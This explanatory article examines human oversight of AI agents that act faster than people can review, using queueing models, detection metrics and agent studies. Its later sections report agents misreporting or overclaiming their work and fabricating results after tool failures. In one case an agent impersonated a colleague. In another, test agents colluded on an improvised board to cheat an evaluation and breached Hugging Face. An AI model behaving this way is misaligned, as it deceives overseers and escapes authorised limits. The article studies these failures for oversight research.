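# Human oversight of AI agents that act faster than people can review

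## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person follows what the agent does, notices when something goes wrong, and intervenes while it can still help. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over several steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, uses the word "harness" for the software around the model that turns its text into actions. The harness's settings determine which actions wait for permission and what the person overseeing the agent can see.

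*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. In the paper's account, oversight is more effective the more it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person who is present but changes nothing provides no effective oversight.

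Oversight matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can spot the error and discard it before it changes anything else. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts such "informational" failures with the "operational" failures of agents, whose effects persist after the conversation ends. Early mistakes also spread, as when an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two and later steps build on it.

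Programmers faced this problem earlier than most people. According to figures cited in Anthropic's report on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### One request, thirty steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project before a colleague takes it over. The run might go like this:

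| Time | Step | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | 1 | Lists the project's files |
| 14:00:05 | 2–11 | Reads ten of them |
| 14:00:40 | 12 | Searches the code for any mention of a folder called "results_old" and finds none |
| 14:00:43 | 13 | Deletes the folder |
| 14:00:45 | 14–29 | Renames files, reformats code, removes unused functions |
| 14:02:30 | 30 | Runs the project's tests, which pass |

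The agent then reports that the project is tidy, but the folder held last spring's survey answers. No code referenced the folder because the colleague opens those files by hand, and the tests passed because they didn't use it.

Each row or part of a row here is made up of *steps*. A step is one action, usually a single use of a tool. The *trajectory* is everything the agent did and read between the request and the final report. The *trace* is the record of the trajectory that a person sees or can open, and it may contain much less than the trajectory itself. The *overseer* is whoever is responsible for noticing problems and intervening, here the developer, who also wanted the tidying done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, regard this double role as typical of agents, since users must judge whether the system's steps are safe while pursuing their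 own goal with it. They add that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them.

### Where the overseer stands

The developer could have stood in three places relative to step 13.

When the developer is *in the loop*, the agent needs their approval to proceed past certain points. The harness stops the agent at 14:00:43 and displays an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action, in this case deleting "results_old". The agent waits for an answer, and a refusal prevents the loss completely. However, the developer sees only a folder name and perhaps a line of justification, so they have to remember or check whether the folder matters. The harness also stops the agent only before actions that somebody chose to gate. The agent's weak inference at step 12, that nobody needs a folder no code mentions, triggers no prompt because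 the action at that step is a harmless search.

In *on the loop* oversight, the agent runs by itself while the developer watches its steps on a screen and can stop it. The deletion appears on the screen only after it has happened, and two seconds later the agent is renaming files. A quick developer can halt the run in time to prevent steps 14 to 30, but the folder has already been deleted.

*After the fact*, the developer checks the result or the trace once the agent has finished. The developer can take time to read the whole trace, including how step 13 followed from step 12. It is too late to prevent anything the agent did during the run, but the developer can repair the damage if a copy of the folder exists, and can change the instructions for next time.

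People use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them in most cases by whether the process would produce its output without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If it would, but the person can prevent or change the output, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". They apply this test to a well-known scale of automation from 2000, on which a computer that acts once a human approves sits one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider this step a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more increment. The tidying example supports their view. If the developer has gone to make coffee, the folder stays in place under a gate but is deleted under a ten-second veto.

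Their scheme has no separate category for after-the-fact review. They treat periodic review of logs as a delayed form of being on the loop, which corrects the system's future behaviour but does not change the decision under review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the same distinctions, provides an example. The tutors it studied review records of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers, which the students have already received.

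Whether a review comes before the agent's changes take effect matters more than how late it comes. Suppose the agent had worked on a copy of the project, and its changes could reach the original only after the developer accepted them. The developer would still review the run after it finished, perhaps a day later, but could save the folder by rejecting the changes. By Baum and Laux's test, requiring the developer's acceptance is a gate on the whole run instead of a single step.

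One person can also hold several positions in the same run. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless overridden, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, a developer using a coding agent may have to approve deletions before they happen, but only watch file reads and review the finished project. Saying that there is a "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which actions the loop covers.

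The positions differ in what the human sees as well as when. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. Most developers would approve a plan such as "Tidy the project, remove unused files," for example. An operator who sees every tool call may still miss the one that matters among hundreds. Zhu and Cai also argue that the interaction is "notification rather than control" if the agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks, even though the human appears to be in the loop.

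### Four measures

Two of the measures that recur in the research are error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that a person lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the person flags or blocks. Say the developer's team answers 1,000 approval prompts in a year, 10 of them for harmful actions. If the team approves 4 of those 10, its miss rate is 40%. If it also refuses 99 of the 990 harmless requests, its false alarm rate is 10%, and 6 of its 105 refusals are correct.

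A reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate mean little separately. A reviewer can get a miss rate of zero by refusing every action, which stops the agent from doing any work, or a false alarm rate of zero by approving every action, including those that should be refused.

The other two measures are times. *Detection delay* runs from the harmful step to the moment someone notices it. The *intervention window* runs from the harmful step to the point at which nobody can prevent or undo its effect any longer. Suppose the only other copy of the survey answers is in last night's backup, which tonight's backup will replace at midnight. The window is then just under ten hours. If the colleague asks for the data at 15:00, the detection delay is about an hour, and the developer restores the folder. If the colleague asks the next morning, the answers are lost. Repair takes time too, so the condition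 for saving the folder is

detection delay + time needed to act < intervention window.

The length of the window depends on the backup schedule, not on the developer's skill or attention. With no backup, the window is zero, and only someone who sees the step before it runs can prevent the loss. Steps in the same trajectory can have very different windows. Someone can restore a renamed file's old name a month later, but a sender cannot take back an email that has reached its recipient.

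All four measures apply equally to a *monitor*, an automated system, often another AI model, that checks an agent's steps. *StepShield* (2026) tests how early detectors catch agents that depart from their authorised task. In one example, a detector raises a flag at step 4 of 20 and prevents 80% of the harmful actions downstream. In a separate example, the flag comes at step 48 and is useful only for investigating what happened. The test scores an early detector at 0.89 for early intervention and a late one at 0.23, a gap that standard accuracy figures do not show. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that a label marking a whole run as harmful identifies neither the step that called for intervention nor the earlier evidence for it, so researchers need labels for single steps to train a monitor to intervene in time.

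Earlier intervention is not always better, however. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for flights that selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It types the airport code there at step 4, identifies the mistake at step 5 and reopens the airline's page at step 8 to continue. An overseer who stopped the run at step 3 would have been right about the error but gained little. The study treats the decision as a tradeoff between stopping early and waiting, which causes delay and lets the agent keep acting. Typing in the wrong box is easy to correct, but waiting at step 13 of the tidying run would have meant losing the folder.

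### Wiener's argument from 1960

The worry that people may be too slow to oversee machines is older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, challenged the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but argued that this understanding could come after the machine had finished its task. Human criticism of machines, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." For example, a car may already have run into a wall by the time its driver reacts and stops it.

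This argument applies to any machine that is fast and precise over a limited range of tasks, even if it cannot outthink people. Wiener did have an example of surprising performance, programs that learned to beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but the point about timing does not depend on it.

He also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain gets no information about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late that they should use it. In the tidying run, the developer on the loop had a stop button throughout, but at 14:00:43 they had no sign that this folder was different from the other clutter.

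Wiener offered analogies but no measurements, and his car analogy is misleading in one respect, since nobody can undo a collision. His example of a bottle factory is closer to the ordinary case. If the factory is set to maximise production, its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even when production is slow, because the stock builds up before the owner learns of the problem. It is the inequality above with months in place of hours. Wiener's remedy was that human understanding should develop in step with the machine's performance. That standard is very demanding for an agent that takes thirty steps in under three minutes, and a backup kept for a month would have served the developer just as well.

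### What European law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal statement of what an overseer should be able to do. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

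- understand its capacities and limitations and watch its operation for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the law calls automation bias;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article ties these measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't limit what share of faults an overseer may miss or how long an overseer may take to notice one. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but give little indication of whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

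There is also some disagreement over whether an approval prompt satisfies Article 14. Baum and Laux argue that a prompt alone does not, because the article requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene. In their view, someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without real judgement is just part of the process. They would reserve "overseer" for the person in the corrective role, who may also have the duty to approve. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, to include the user who answers the prompts, but are no more confident that answering them amounts to oversight. They report that repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

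Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I. According to the National Law Review's summary, Annex III covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14, while one that tidies a developer's project ordinarily would not. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

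The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, confirms both dates and lists late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. By then, standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Agents may get separate attention. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's advisory forum discussed them in November as a possible subject for its advice.

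### When a person changes the outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI risks, gives a more practical list than the legal one. On its account, approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. At the approval gate, the developer had the time, authority and means, but relied on a folder name as evidence. On the loop, the same developer had a stop button but only about two seconds to use it. The trace would have explained everything the next morning, but by then the backup had been overwritten.

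An organisation could truthfully describe any of these arrangements as human oversight. To establish when a person in one of these positions changes the outcome, the evidence has to show how often they notice the harmful step and whether they notice it in time to act.

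## When actions arrive faster than a person can read them

The tidying agent took 30 steps in two and a half minutes, which left five seconds to read each one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple way to work out whether a reader can keep up. If actions arrive at an average of λ per minute and one person can review μ per minute, the pile of unread actions grows by λ − μ every minute whenever λ is larger than μ.

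Suppose a developer's agents take 10 actions a minute and the developer needs 15 seconds to review each, so λ is 10 and μ is 4. The backlog grows by six actions a minute. After an hour the developer has read 240 of 600 actions, and the other 360 would take 90 more minutes even if the agents stopped at once. The delay also grows during the run, so the developer reads an action from minute 10 at minute 25, and one from minute 60 at minute 150. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, makes the same point using Little's law. The expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so the wait grows without limit if the backlog does.

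Ten actions a minute is fast for one agent but ordinary for several running at once. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar projects, the median run of Claude Opus 5.5 had 160 steps and lasted 80 minutes, or two steps a minute. GPT-6 Astra took about one step a minute and Gemini 3.8 Flash about four. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured 6.0 to 7.2 steps a minute for three Qwen models, and *Odysseys* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 needs roughly 30 minutes for 100 steps on the web, or about three a minute. The two coding studies count each turn of the model as one step, even if it includes several tool calls.

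Fifteen seconds is probably too short for a careful review. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task. At the average adult reading speed the paper uses, 238 words a minute, reading all of that takes over 13 minutes, or 67 seconds per action. In 15 seconds a person reads about 60 words. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds, which are of the same order as 15 seconds, but intervening differs from reading every step.

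No backlog forms if the agent must wait for approval before each action. But each action then takes 21 seconds instead of 6, because the agent spends 6 seconds producing it and 15 seconds waiting. An hour's work takes three and a half hours, and the developer spends two and a half of them reading. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) objected that this defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even so, 22.4% of the people surveyed for the same study refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Short runs can also keep the reading manageable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

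### Delay below the limit

A reviewer who can keep up on average may still be late. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time from an action's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ). For a developer who can review four actions a minute, this gives:

| Actions per minute (λ) | Share of the developer's time spent reviewing | Mean time until review is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
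| 2 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 2.8 | 70% | 50 seconds |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 minutes |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 minutes |
| 3.96 | 99% | 25 minutes |

Going from 3.6 to 3.96 actions a minute adds 10% to the developer's work but makes the delay ten times longer, because actions sometimes come in bunches. The developer can't read ahead in the quiet minutes before a bunch, and a busier developer has fewer quiet minutes afterwards to catch up.

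The formula assumes that actions arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and that one person reviews actions in order of arrival, without breaks, for long enough that the averages settle. If an action arrived exactly every 16 seconds and took exactly 15 to review, no action would wait. A single agent is closer to that regular pattern than the formula assumes, because each of its steps follows the last. Actions bunch together more when several agents work at once, and a large backlog builds up when the developer goes to lunch.

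More reviewers help, but it may take three people reading continuously to cover one developer's agents. *SARC* (2026), a design for building rules into agent systems, applies the multiple-reviewer version of the formula to the cases an agent refers to people. At 10 actions a minute, two people who each review four a minute would never catch up. Three would finish a review 36 seconds after the action on average, including 21 seconds before the review starts.

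They probably couldn't sustain it either, since each would be busy 83% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Errors that escape review also take up human attention later, as rework. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a workflow is stable only if review and rework together take less attention than people have available. Suppose one action in twenty needs three minutes of repair later. The average human time per action rises from 15 seconds to 24, and the developer can handle 2.5 actions a minute instead of 4. A developer who skims to keep up may therefore fall further behind, if skimming lets enough errors through.

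### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on a version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1.

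Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If an agent can work unattended for 10 minutes and each check takes 2, the developer can check five others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is six agents.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that the formula leaves out some problems. Interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing, and a robot can seem to be making good progress while it drives into a dead end. Olsen and Wood later tested the idea on simulated robots in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they observed a plateau at about eight robots and thought the plateau depended heavily on the task.

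The larger correction came from including the time drones spend waiting for attention, which the formula ignores. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone that needed help. Drones that had to wait in line waited an average of 35.0 seconds, but when the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed attention, the delay averaged 263.7 seconds. Adding the waits to the interaction time in the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. In the agent example, an average of three minutes before the developer notices a problem would cut the fan-out from six to three.

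The 36% reduction came from an interface on which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Automation had removed much of the operators' work, but they still lost time to problems they hadn't noticed. The percentages are rough because only three people used each interface, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting at both workloads (63% and 72%).

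Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes older models' overestimates of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, partly to their use of neglect time. That measure mixes what a robot can do alone with how its operator chooses to divide attention. A model that separated the two predicted fan-out better in three experiments. Operators could handle more robots when they commanded them in groups, but individual robots became harder to observe and direct.

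Nobody has a good general figure for the neglect time of AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is a poor substitute because, as Zhu and Cai point out, it measures the difficulty of tasks and not how long an agent can safely go unattended. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long people need to do them. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in one hour, or make its worst mistake in the first minute.

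Long and colleagues measured how many agents 16 developers ran at once during short coding tasks, once with their usual tools and once with a dashboard for parallel agents. The average peak was 2.31 agents without the dashboard and 3.25 with it. The developers completed tickets 63% faster with the dashboard, but reported no significant gain in control or in their success at redirecting the agents. The study counted agents in use, so even 3.25 may be more than these developers could oversee well.

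According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during a week in June. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6% had five or more working at once. The heaviest 1% of OpenAI's employees had about 71 hours of agent work running in an average day. If agents took only one step a minute, that would be 4,260 steps, and reading them at 15 seconds each would take nearly 18 hours.

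*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. Each new agent raises the arrival rate λ but not the review rate μ. A developer who can review 240 actions an hour covers 40% of them when agents take 600 an hour, 20% at 1,200 and 10% at 2,400. Connected agents are even harder to oversee because failures can also come from their interactions. Three agents form three pairs that could affect one another, and ten agents form 45.

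### Reading only a sample

An overseer who can't read everything can still read some of it. Let *f* be the share of actions the overseer reads, chosen at random, and *d* the probability of recognising a harmful action on reading it. The chance of catching any particular harmful action is then *fd*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *fd*. If a run contains *k* harmful steps and each is caught or missed independently, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *fd*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

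1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*.

If an overseer reads 10% of actions and recognises half of the harmful ones they read, they have a 5% chance of discovering a single harmful step. The chance of finding at least one rises to 40% with ten harmful steps and 90% with 45. Spot checks are therefore much better at revealing a repeated fault than at catching one bad deletion. In each case, the overseer still misses 95% of harmful steps on average.

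Half may be too high for *d*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Using that value would lower the chances to 1.4% for one harmful step and 13% for ten.

Assuming independence is also optimistic. If ten harmful steps all look innocent for the same reason, an overseer who misreads one will probably misread the rest. In the extreme case, the overseer has a 50% chance of being able to recognise this kind of fault, and recognises either every instance they review or none. The chance of finding at least one of the ten then falls from 40% to 33%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many times the fault is repeated.

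### Whether the check comes in time

A reviewer can prevent damage from a harmful step only by noticing it, deciding what to do, and stopping the agent or undoing the step within the intervention window. When actions queue for review, the time needed to notice a harmful one includes its wait in the queue as well as the reading. In the overloaded example, noticing alone takes 90 minutes for an action taken at the end of the first hour. That would leave time to restore a folder from a backup that lasts until midnight, but not to stop a message that a mail program holds for 10 seconds before sending.

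Reading faster helps in the first case. A developer who reviews each action in 5 seconds instead of 15 can handle 12 a minute, and under the simple queue model the mean delay falls to 30 seconds, but the message has still gone by then. Bringing the mean down to 10 seconds would require reviewing each action in under four seconds, with no time left to decide or press anything. When the window is two seconds, even a developer with no backlog would have only those two seconds to read, judge and stop the action.

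Under the same assumptions, 37% of reviews take longer than the mean and 5% take more than three times the mean, so a mean equal to the window would still leave 37% of reviews unfinished when the window closes. To finish 95% of reviews within a three-minute window, the developer needs a mean of about one minute. At four reviews a minute, that allows three actions a minute.

*SARC* makes the comparison part of the system's design. The system's designers have to state how long a referred action can wait, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers by then. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. If the system then approved the order automatically, the human check would disappear whenever managers were busiest. Refusing the order keeps the check, but understaffing then blocks legitimate purchases.

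### Steps are not alike

The queue model's weakest assumption is that every action needs a similar amount of attention. Most actions are harmless, and many take only a glance to check. A developer can review sixteen file renamings as a group, but judging one deletion may require reading everything the agent read beforehand.

Sorting the actions can therefore help more than reading them faster. Suppose nine of the 10 actions each minute are file reads and searches that a rule lets through, and the tenth takes the developer 30 seconds to review. Only one action then needs review each minute, the developer can review two, and the mean delay is one minute. This depends on the rule letting through only harmless actions, and this rule would have let through the misleading search at step 12 of the tidying run.

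When a reviewer is near capacity, the share of actions that still need review after sorting strongly affects the delay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. If those shares applied to our 10 actions a minute, with 15 seconds for each review, the mean delay would be 12.5 minutes for the first system and just under one minute for the second.

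The model also assumes that the reviewer stays equally attentive however many actions arrive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead has each referred action use up some of a limited supply of attention. In its simulations, safety was highest when the system referred only some actions to the person, and fell as it referred more. The simulations used scored actions and no human reviewers, so the best referral rate for real people is still unknown. The spot-check formula shows how tiredness could cause this loss. A reviewer who reads a tenth of the actions and recognises half of the harmful ones among them catches 5% of all harmful actions, the same share as a reviewer who reads half of the actions but is so tired that they recognise only a tenth of the harmful ones.

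## What a check of the final result leaves out

An overseer who has no time to read an agent's steps can still check its finished work. In the tidying example, the developer might look through the renamed files, see that the tests pass and accept the result. This takes a few minutes whether the agent took 30 steps or 3,000, and it can show whether the agent did the task. But it may not show that the agent changed something outside the result, relied on a false assumption, misdescribed its work in the closing report, or acted on messages from other agents that nobody read.

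### Effects outside the result

A list of changed files would have shown that the survey folder was deleted, but it wouldn't show an email the agent sent, a payment it made or a setting it changed in another system.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a published run with two side effects of this kind. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes.

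Anyone checking the result would see at once that there was no repository and no server. They would have no particular reason to look for a renamed administrator account or a message to the wrong colleague, and running the task again wouldn't fix either problem. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything in a shared system. An overseer who read a random tenth of the actions would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those two.

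The study's sample can't show how common such side effects are, because the agents didn't touch any shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 failed runs analysed.

### Errors that enter early

Those 95 runs do show where errors begin. The study, published in November 2026, took them from two public collections of failures by multi-agent systems. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming. An instance of the AI model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. It also noted where the fault became visible, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and which kinds of control could have caught it.

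In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed in the output was 67% of the run. In a 30-step run, that would mean a fault at about step 5 that showed at about step 25. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were invented facts or results, and 11% were observations the agent misread or dropped.

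The errors commonly spread when one agent formed a wrong belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In ten runs this happened at the start, when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The team's answer might be right for the task it received, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the original request to see the problem.

In 68 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to check noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A user who saw only the final list would not know this. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next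 action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

The study also judged which controls would have seen the fault and been able to act on it:

| Control | Share of the 95 runs it would have reached |
| --- | --- |
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
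| A rule that stops runs that are getting nowhere | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

The percentages in the table are uncertain because they are one AI model's judgements and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The study reports no human check of the annotations, although the model placed the fault within one step of a human-labelled "decisive" step in 59% of the 88 runs. The study also covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain contradictory evidence too, so a judge that reacted to every contradiction could raise many false alarms. The finding that errors start early is better supported, because the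 study cites a separate analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same pattern.

A simple text search, without an annotator, also showed that a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced, and someone who read only the answer could not have known that.

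### Reports that misstate the work

People who delegate a task usually get a written report and use it to decide what to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such a report was wrong. A user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found its mistake only after the user complained. Its new routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

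The agent had edited the code, so a glance at the changes would have supported the report. Only running the program showed that the fix didn't work.

To estimate how often agents misreport their work, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the record of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. This broad definition includes claims that a feature works when the agent hadn't established that it did, even if the claim turned out to be true. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69% overstated the success of the task. Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

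*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a narrower claim that is easier to check, an agent's account of what its review covered. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. They then counted the files the agents had opened. The standard was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file, and every set of files was small enough for the models to take in at once.

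The agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. The other 774 runs divided as follows:

- in 409, the agent claimed a complete review;
- in 213, it said nothing about the gap;
- in 152, it admitted that it hadn't covered everything.

A reader of these reports would therefore learn little from the absence of a warning. Of the 988 runs in which the agent admitted no gap, only 37% had covered every file. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

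Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer with little time should spend it on the reports that claim success.

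#### Why agents conceal failure

Some false reports of success may be careless, but in other cases the agent had already noted the failure. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, the agent had to revoke a security credential. Its tools failed, and it noted that it didn't know whether the credential still worked. The security procedure required independent verification before the job could count as complete, but the agent's instructions also urged it to go ahead and report success. It reported the revocation as complete. A manager who relied on that report might leave a working credential with someone who shouldn't have it.

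*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) uses the term "upward deception" for when agents hide failure from the people they report to. It argues that agents can do this without intending to deceive. Models learn to give fluent answers that look like completed tasks, and they tend to do so even when a tool fails. The agent may also see the failure only as a short line of text, with no instructions about what to do next, so it treats the failure as a minor glitch and fills in what is missing.

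*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) provides experimental evidence that weak error signals matter. Agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly marked the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which named a failure state the agent could report, cut dishonest answers about tenfold. None of the nine production prompts audited in the study told the agent what to do when a tool failed.

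That remedy might not have helped with the credential, because the agent had recognised the failure and its instructions pushed it to report success anyway. In the file reviews, Smyth and colleagues broke no tools, put no pressure on the agents and gave them tasks they could finish, yet four-fifths of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. An overseer can't tell from the report alone whether there is a problem or what caused it, and needs to look at some evidence that the agent didn't write.

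When one agent delegates to others, it may also repeat their claims in its report without checking them, so the person reviewing the result reads a summary of summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Messages between agents

Delegation at least goes through an official channel that the overseer could inspect. Agents can also communicate in ways nobody planned. Reid and colleagues list communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the risks of multi-agent systems.

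The clearest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate, closed environments, and many ran for days. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

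The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised on an internal server, and used it to look for ways to cheat on the test. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored.

These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The dates below come from that report and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

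| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people or monitoring systems saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
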